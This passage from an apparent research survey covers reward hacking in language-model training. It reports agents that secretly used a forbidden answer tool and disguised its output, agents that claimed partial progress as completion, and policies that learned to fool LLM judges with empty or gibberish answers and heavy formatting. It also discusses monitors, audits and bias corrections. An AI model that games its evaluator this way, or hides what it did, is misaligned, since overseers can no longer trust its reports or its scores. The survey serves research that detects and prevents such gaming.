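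Lang and colleagues classify the skipped installation as both overjustification and deceptive inflation. The trusting person would have underestimated the best policy's return by 0.25 on average but never underestimates the return of the idle policy, which is also truly lower. The formal definition of overjustification is therefore looser than the name suggests, because an agent can meet it without showing anyone anything.

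The researchers tested these predictions with a simulated person. They fitted a reward model to that person's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of event sequences and then calculated the best policy under it. As they varied the penalty and the belief, the agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA setting and in all but four NumPy settings. These results confirm the algebra, but they provide no evidence about real people or language models because the simulated person follows the theory's own equations.

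### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a simpler case, in which the reward includes only some of the attributes a person cares about and limited resources force trade-offs among them. In one example, a recommendation system has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of ad revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1.

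Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing the incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns on every attribute ensure under some technical conditions. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and the optimization must continue until the reward can rise no further. The need for an attribute that can keep falling limits how widely the result applies, because some attributes have a minimum, such as the amount of scenery in a picture, which can't fall below zero.

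Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to make utility rise with the reward. The system can hold every omitted attribute constant, although that is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. Or the person can keep updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a small reward for an intermediate step makes the highest-scoring policy stay at that step and never pursue the goal.

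### Applying the theory to programs

Lang and colleagues model a person with beliefs, so extending their theory to automatic checkers is an analogy. Some of the theory fits programs better than people, because a text-recognition program normally gives the same picture the same score, and training uses that score directly, without assumptions about how people choose. A basic limit also carries over. As a reader pointed out under Lang's blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You*, no reward based on observations can favour the better of two outcomes that look the same.

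Oversized lettering resembles overjustification in its effect but not in its cause. A person who marks down an empty log suspects a hidden failure, and a longer log removes the suspicion, whereas a recognizer that gives slanted lettering 0.50 has misread it. The recognizer also receives the whole picture and extracts only a string from it, which makes it more like an evaluator with too little expertise. Lang's post leaves that case for future work.

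A more serious difficulty is that overestimation and underestimation make sense only if apparent and true value are on the same scale, and a recognizer's 0.95 is not an estimate of what a picture is worth. Adding 100 to every apparent return in the worked example would not affect training. But the evaluator would then overestimate the silent success by 95 and the logged success by 100, so choosing the long log would count as deceptive inflation instead of overjustification. When the evaluator is a program, the two labels mean something only after a reference judgement has fixed the scale. Right-or-wrong answers avoid the problem. As Lang's post explains, average overestimation is then the share of all outputs that are false positives.

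Language-model agents provide some evidence that the effect occurs outside small examples. Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions by searching, and rewarded them only for the outcome. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that held the correct answers. Use of this tool rose from under 1% to almost 100%, and the share of questions answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. The trained agents actively disguised the tool's use much less often, presenting its output as ordinary search results in 5 to 15% of cases. Li and colleagues write that such training drives deception to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but their figures support this only for the search task. In a shopping task, forbidden tool use per episode fell for all three models.

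The theory of Lang and colleagues leaves out that many agents also write the report their evaluator reads. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of nine models, one run with a misleading report got a higher task-completion score than the run it was compared with. *DecepEval* (2026) found that incentives in the prompt could lead agents to report partial progress as full completion. Both benchmarks tested existing models, so they show what an evaluator who reads only the report would miss, but not what training on that evaluator's ratings would do.

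### Modelling what the evaluator cannot see

If developers knew the evaluator's belief, they could interpret the feedback correctly. They would first infer each observation's apparent return from people's choices, then look for true returns that would produce those values under that belief. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings of their installation examples where ordinary training had selected a suboptimal policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three, but in the fourth, a CUDA setting, the agent kept suppressing errors.

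The method can fail because the feedback may fit several sets of values. In the worked example, we can learn only that an empty log is worth 5 on average from the evaluator's choices. Returns of 10 for a silent success and −1 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do returns of 0 and 11, since 11 × 5/11 is also 5. A learning algorithm that picks the wrong pair will train the agent to hide failures, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's belief.

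Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the returns that some reward on individual states could produce and that leaves all apparent returns the same. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the same states also appear in sequences that the person can identify, and those sequences determine the states' rewards. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same with or without error suppression, so the feedback determines only an average of the two rewards. One of the three successes was a CUDA setting with this ambiguity, and the researchers attribute it to luck. They also construct a case where values that fit all the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does.

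It is also hard to know what the human evaluator believes. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But nobody holds a belief about every possible sequence of events in a complex task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. Its guarantee holds only if the model of beliefs is broad enough to include the evaluator's actual beliefs. Li and colleagues doubt that beliefs specified by hand can work for tasks in free-form language.

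The alternative is to let the evaluator see more, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements of partial observations, which take less effort, with a few more demanding ones based on the full record. Li and colleagues gave the full record to a second model, the monitor, and trained it to expose deception while the agent was training. In the search task, the agents stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 38 to 47% of the questions correctly without it. With an untrained monitor, the agents still used the tool in 25 to 97% of cases.

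## Answer checkers: fixed formats, empty answers and which loophole a model finds

Verifiers still make mistakes on problems with known answers, even though they only have to compare two answers. A rule-based program rejects many right answers written in an unexpected form, so training pushes the policy toward a fixed format. A language-model judge recognizes more of those answers, but it may also accept text that contains no answer, and a policy can learn to write that text instead of solving the problem.

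### Right answers in the wrong form

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used answer-matching programs on problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The simplest program, which mainly compares strings, rejected 14% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, rejected 7% and 8%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the answer key had π/4.

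The programs missed more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers the programs often misjudge.

Suppose a policy gives half of its correct angles in degrees and half in radians, and the answer key uses radians. Only the answers in radians earn a reward, so training moves the policy toward radians. Until the policy stops using degrees, training also discourages the sound reasoning behind its correct answers in degrees.

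Training with a verifier that rejects correct answers measurably lowers the model's final scores. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with a rule-based program as the verifier. When a small language model rechecked every answer the program rejected, the average reached 57.3%, and longer training with the program alone did not close the gap. On science questions, where the program recognized only 47% of the correct answers, adding a different judge raised the score by 3.6 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences between them may be luck.

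Developers often also reward the format directly, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) treats this reward as part of the usual training setup.

### How much of the gain is formatting

Researchers often use the same kind of program to grade the trained model. If the starting model solved a problem but put the answer where the program couldn't find it, learning the format alone will raise its score.

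*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) isolates this effect by giving a reward of 1 whenever the program can find a final answer, right or wrong. A small Qwen mathematics model trained this way still improved significantly, though less than with a reward for correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares a method that rewards a model for being confident with a baseline that rewards only the format. The confidence method usually did better, but the baseline sometimes matched or slightly beat it. According to the paper, the format may be all the model has left to learn on a very easy benchmark.

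Grading the same outputs strictly and leniently gives more direct evidence. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites an analysis of a model's internal features during training, which found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened those related to formatting, such as the marks around a final answer. Accuracy rose far more when the grader counted only answers in the trained format than when it accepted any readable answer.

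The share of a gain that comes from formatting depends on how often the starting model already used the expected form, so these results don't give a single figure. Much of the evidence also comes from Qwen models. For a particular model, researchers can grade responses leniently before and after training, and any remaining improvement is not formatting. *Same Answer, New Box* also cites a finding that changing the answer-extraction program affects the score only if a response has no final answer line or one that contradicts its reasoning. The problem should therefore shrink for models that reliably end with a clear answer.

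Rewarding only the final answer can also remove the reasoning from a model's output. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model on problems about the longest increasing subsequence in a list. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. These answers became more consistent, but the model remained poor at identifying the subsequence itself. On a scheduling task, similar training improved both.

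An answer key cannot detect whether a model reached a correct answer through valid reasoning. As Gupta and Joshi point out, if the developer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The same applies when a model passes a rule-learning task by listing cases instead of learning the rule.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve the second-opinion judge. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rule-based program had not accepted, the share of correct answers that the model accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

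The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, but training against it gave worse results. After about 450 rounds, the reward jumped, and the success rate measured by GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original judge. On science questions, it scored 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

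The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it used genuine attempts at the problems. A judge can grade those well and still accept text that no genuine attempt would contain. Huang and colleagues found that the original judge also accepted many empty answers, but the policy did not exploit this in their runs.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the same problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and often just introduced a solution without giving one. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten answers without content, including punctuation marks, a blank space and short openings in several languages. Each judge received these as responses to questions from five test sets, along with the correct answers.

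| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one empty answer on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
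| The same, plus 20,000 empty openings marked wrong | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The larger Qwen model agrees with people more often than the smaller one but accepts about five times as many empty answers. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the larger model's average acceptance rate for these answers from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%, so it was not a reliable fix.

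Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped much more on mathematics than on general reasoning. The larger model's rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one mathematics set, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs the question.

This result complicates the finding of Huang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned judge received the question and the original judge did not, which may partly explain why one was more vulnerable than the other. It can't be the only factor, because xVerify, another judge they tested, also received the question and accepted almost no empty answers.

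The last two rows of the table also show that fine-tuning can make a judge much harder to fool. Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 graded answers, and adding the empty openings removed most of the remaining errors. Still, even if ten fixed answers rarely fool the judge, a policy might find others that do during training.

Whether a judge writes out its reasoning may also matter. Huang and colleagues suggest that an empty answer can steer a judge's written reasoning toward acceptance, which can't happen with xVerify because it gives only a verdict. When they used a version of xVerify in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. That makes xVerify a promising choice, although the result comes from a single training run.

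### Which loophole comes first

A judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, and its acceptance rates alone don't determine which one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that a pattern earns reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, which they express as the expected number of rewarded outputs per training step:

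exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of outputs per step, and p is the share of them that follow the pattern. FPR is the false-positive rate, which here means the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

In a training step with 256 outputs, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns, on average, 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1 rewards. A second pattern, produced 2% of the time and accepted 90% of the time, earns about 4.6. Training should favor the first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second.

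The policy in this study, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever produced such patterns on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 outputs matched any of the 14 patterns studied. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This let them test the same judge with the same pattern at three different frequencies.

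They trained these policies in 36 runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. Only the judge gave rewards, while a rule-based checker separately recorded which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the share of outputs that were of that kind and wrong but accepted was at least 5 percentage points higher than before training in two tests in a row.

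A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the policy produces it multiplied by the verifier's false-positive rate on it. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

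These 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Exposure also has a smaller advantage in predicting whether the policy exploits a given pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 in the 24 main runs and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. The false-positive rate is therefore useful for predicting whether a pattern will be exploited, but it is a poor guide to which pattern comes first.

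In a cleaner test, six further runs each had their own starting policy with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the 12 runs, the starting step was close to 281 divided by the exposure, or about step 45 for the first pattern in the example and step 60 for the second. This fits a simple explanation in which exploitation begins once a pattern has received enough rewards. The patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began.

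Lyu and colleagues also included the two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, as the judges' exposures predicted. Huang and colleagues had suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues' result suggests a simpler reason: the original judge rewarded the relevant patterns too rarely.

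The study's main limit is that it used one small policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, with patterns planted on purpose. No exploitation occurred in the control runs. The study therefore shows which pattern wins once a policy already produces several, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary policy reaches that point. The policy of Huang and colleagues reached that point without planting, but it was larger and had produced about 3.7 million outputs by round 450, compared with 76,800 in each run here, so a rare pattern had many more chances to appear.

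### Why hard problems invite exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems (which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts) and none on easy ones (solved five to seven times). Part of the difference comes from how the training algorithm compares answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting value, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer.

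Let q be the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts, with a score of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An accepted answer is 1 − q above the average, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing gives

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, and 0.35 if it is one of seven. An empty answer that passes on a problem where every other answer in the group fails therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement as one that passes alongside six others.

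In the first ten training steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejections matter as well. A rejected answer has an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))). Averaging over acceptances and rejections gives

average advantage of a pattern = √(7/8) × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

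A pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. Suppose a pattern passes 60% of the time. Its average advantage is 0.90 on hard problems, where q is 0.21, and −0.08 on easy ones, where q is 0.64. Training would reinforce the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones, where honest answers pass more often. This helps explain why some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread on easy problems.

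The experiment supports this account. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the model exploited the checker only on the hard problems. In no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. However, the easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The same formula explains why exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit, which may not last. If the pattern with a 60% acceptance rate comes to make up most of the policy's outputs, the average acceptance rate is also close to 60%, so the pattern no longer has an advantage. The pattern with a 90% rate still has one, and it will take over if the policy keeps producing it. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300.

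### Which errors are harmless

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring result. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored each program by the share of its three tests it passed. In the main experiment, they added errors by reversing every test result in randomly chosen groups of programs. They always evaluated the trained models with the correct results.

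With no added errors, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. Adding errors to up to 20% of groups lowered this score by less than 1 percentage point on average, and adding them to 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 20%, however, the data are also consistent with a drop of nearly 3 points. At 40%, the best score in each run was on average 8 points lower than without errors, and at 50% it was 30 points lower.

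As with other random noise, the training signal is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Both rates here equal the share of reversed groups, so at 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. At 50%, the correct and reversed results cancel out.

Even at 50%, the best scores averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for failing to put the program in a marked code block, and the evaluation score included the same penalty. The rise is about a quarter of the gain from error-free training, which gives another indication of how much formatting can contribute. This estimate is rough because the four runs varied widely and the average uses each run's best score.

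A verifier's quirk does more damage than random errors because the policy can learn to trigger it. If a verifier randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, a lone punctuation mark passes no more often than any other wrong answer. But a judge with a quirk might accept that mark 90% of the time, while real attempts at a hard problem pass about 20% of the time, so training favours the mark.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the flaws in a real set of tests stay attached to the same tasks. A policy that finds a wrong program the tests accept can earn the reward again whenever that task returns. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not represent such lasting flaws.

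Their results with language-model judges look more like those of Huang and colleagues. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced the tests, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs. They did only one run per judge.

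Random errors may not be harmless for every model either. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues predict that if good answers still score higher on average, noise only slows learning, and enough extra computation should make up for the delay. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that prediction on two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The accuracy gap from noise persisted even when the models made many more attempts at each problem.

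Researchers also disagree about whether training creates reward hacking or only reveals what the starting model already did. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes evidence for both views. The exposure results suggest that the two views are partly compatible, because training can make a pattern common only after the policy has produced it. The paper also reports that two verifier fixes can remove the same number of errors and still lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The choice of which errors to remove can therefore matter far more than the number removed.

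### Finding the errors before training

Developers can use exposure to choose which errors to fix first, but blocking one pattern may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four repeated runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but already accepted 26% of all outputs, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

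Monitoring the reward during training will not reliably reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during training is generally not enough to identify the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Developers also need some separate judgements of correctness, which the researchers call audits. Developers can use audits to correct the training signal so that accepted wrong answers become less likely and correct ones more likely, but only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors.

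An audit for known patterns before training can be fairly small. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 outputs from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% as many as one training run produces. If a pattern never appeared in the sample, its exposure was very probably below 0.2, and no pattern in the 36 runs spread from an exposure below 1.92. A longer run, or one with more outputs per step, would require a larger sample because rarer patterns could then spread.

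## Quality judges: length, lists and covered rubric points

A request to explain blood test results can have many good answers, so an answer key can't be used to grade them. For such tasks, the verifier is usually a learned reward model or a language-model judge. These quality judges tend to reward features that often accompany good answers, such as length, lists and bold type, and training can make those features more common without making the answers better. Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of points that an answer should cover. A policy can then learn to cover more points while making more mistakes.

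### How formatting earns reward

Reward models can learn these biases from the preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so a reward model could predict about two thirds of these choices from the formatting alone. Once the reward model favors lists, the policy can raise its score on almost any prompt by turning paragraphs into bullet points, which is much easier than making them more accurate.

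Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured these biases in people, GPT-4 and open preference models. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of the rejected ones. For bold type, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. In a set judged by GPT-4, 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones used bold type. These gaps don't prove bias, because better models may use more formatting. The researchers therefore removed a single feature from answers that had it and asked judges to compare the two versions. The table shows how often some of the judges favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. An unbiased judge would favour it about 50% of the time.

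| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to reduce several biases, but not its preferences for bold type and lists. After retraining, its preference for bold type was weaker, but its preference for lists was stronger.

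A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a training set, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was always labeled as better. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained against these reward models used more formatting, and so did a policy trained against a reward model that had seen only the cleaned data. The effect was strongest when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score.

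### Length in training from human feedback

Early work on this problem was mainly concerned with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions and dialogue. Outputs grew longer in all three, and the average on general questions rose from 100 to 230 tokens. The longer answer was preferred in only 56 to 63% of pairs in the preference data, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

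The researchers compared outputs of similar length from before and after training to measure how much of the reward gain came from length. Only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the policy trained on the learned reward (58%). The results on the other two sets were just as close.

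Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers, but length can't be the whole explanation. On general questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

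According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the same tendency appears in direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the length of a Qwen model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

On school mathematics, however, the bias seems to have reversed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. An older model did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models did so less often when the correct solution was verbose (56 to 71%) than when it was concise (75 to 85%). A general length penalty would worsen the newer models' bias against verbose solutions.

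### A judge with the right answer

Formatting can influence a judge even when the judge has the correct answer. Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes 16 training runs, one of which went wrong. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o graded each response against the known answer. After about 400 steps, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, as graded by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

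Su then tested the original and final models on 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Measure | Original model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o marks the response correct | 5.3% | 31.3% |
| Response contains the known answer or its main words | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o marks it correct after GPT-4o adds headings and bullets | 17.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o marks it correct after GPT-5 reformats it | 20.0% | 30.0% |

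The model had not learned more answers. The known answer was missing from 85% of the responses that GPT-4o marked correct. Su does not explain why the final score of 31.3% is so far below the 95% seen during training. Both figures are far above the share of responses with the right answer.

The judge's errors were also systematic rather than random. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, and the scores averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. At least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time, so a majority vote over repeated grades from this judge would not have fixed the errors.

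On HotpotQA, 59% of the final model's responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. To test whether style alone could raise the score, Su asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to reformat the responses without changing the answers. The original model's score more than tripled. This suggests that style alone can raise the score, but the larger models know many more facts and may have corrected some answers as they rewrote them. Counting the known answers again after reformatting would have tested whether they did.

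Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt asking only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem had occurred in only one of 16 runs with the original instructions.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a deployed model's habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions each as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

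OpenAI had trained the model's Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same tasks. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions grew at almost the same relative rate without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in later training data, some of it written by models, and this may have reinforced the habit.

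OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI doesn't describe a training run without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. But the explanation is convincing because the habit was concentrated in one personality and that personality's reward favoured the words.

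### When a bias is also a preference

Many people like structure and detail, so a judge that favours lists may be predicting their preferences correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

On average, the automatic judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed least about lists, in about 15% of pairs, so favouring lists largely matches human preference. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so favouring those features is clearly a quirk of the models. Disagreement about length was also substantial.

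Even a real preference can become a problem in training. The participants compared one structured answer with one less structured answer, which doesn't show that they would want lists in every response, such as a letter of condolence. A policy can earn the same credit for lists each time, so training can push it to use them more often than people want. As with lettering in images, one test is whether the formatting follows the request. To test length, researchers can add text until people stop preferring the longer version. Beyond that point, extra length is a form of overjustification if it takes up the reader's time mainly to make the answer look thorough.

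### Length penalties and adjusted rankings

The simplest correction is to subtract points for length, but in two of the three settings Singhal and colleagues tested, the policy's reward no longer rose. In the third, outputs became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary training. Newer methods do better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length, which raised a Qwen model's chat score from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed at about 1,180 tokens. Much of the usual growth in length is therefore unnecessary for a high score on that benchmark.

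Developers can also correct the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all training pairs with bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became less accurate. A better method split the score into two parts, one trained to capture formatting and the other to be independent of it, and kept only the second. The preference for bold type fell from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

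However, removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each. With the penalty, answers became shorter but sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Some of the added confidence may come directly from the penalty, because cutting words such as "probably" is an easy way to shorten an answer.

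Standard tests can miss this kind of substitution because they score a fixed collection of answers, while a policy trained on the corrected reward will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to make that distinction. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery.

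Developers can adjust model rankings in a similar way, so that style counts for less. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with their corrected reward model instead of an ordinary one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. Such a ranking is useful for comparing content, but it corrects only for measured features and also discounts formatting that readers find helpful.

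### Rubrics and weak verifiers

Asking a judge to rate specific qualities seems to reduce format bias. Zhang and colleagues found less of it in a dataset where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness and truthfulness separately. Rubric-based training goes further, giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. A language model decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

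Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models applied the same rubrics to provide the reference judgement. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

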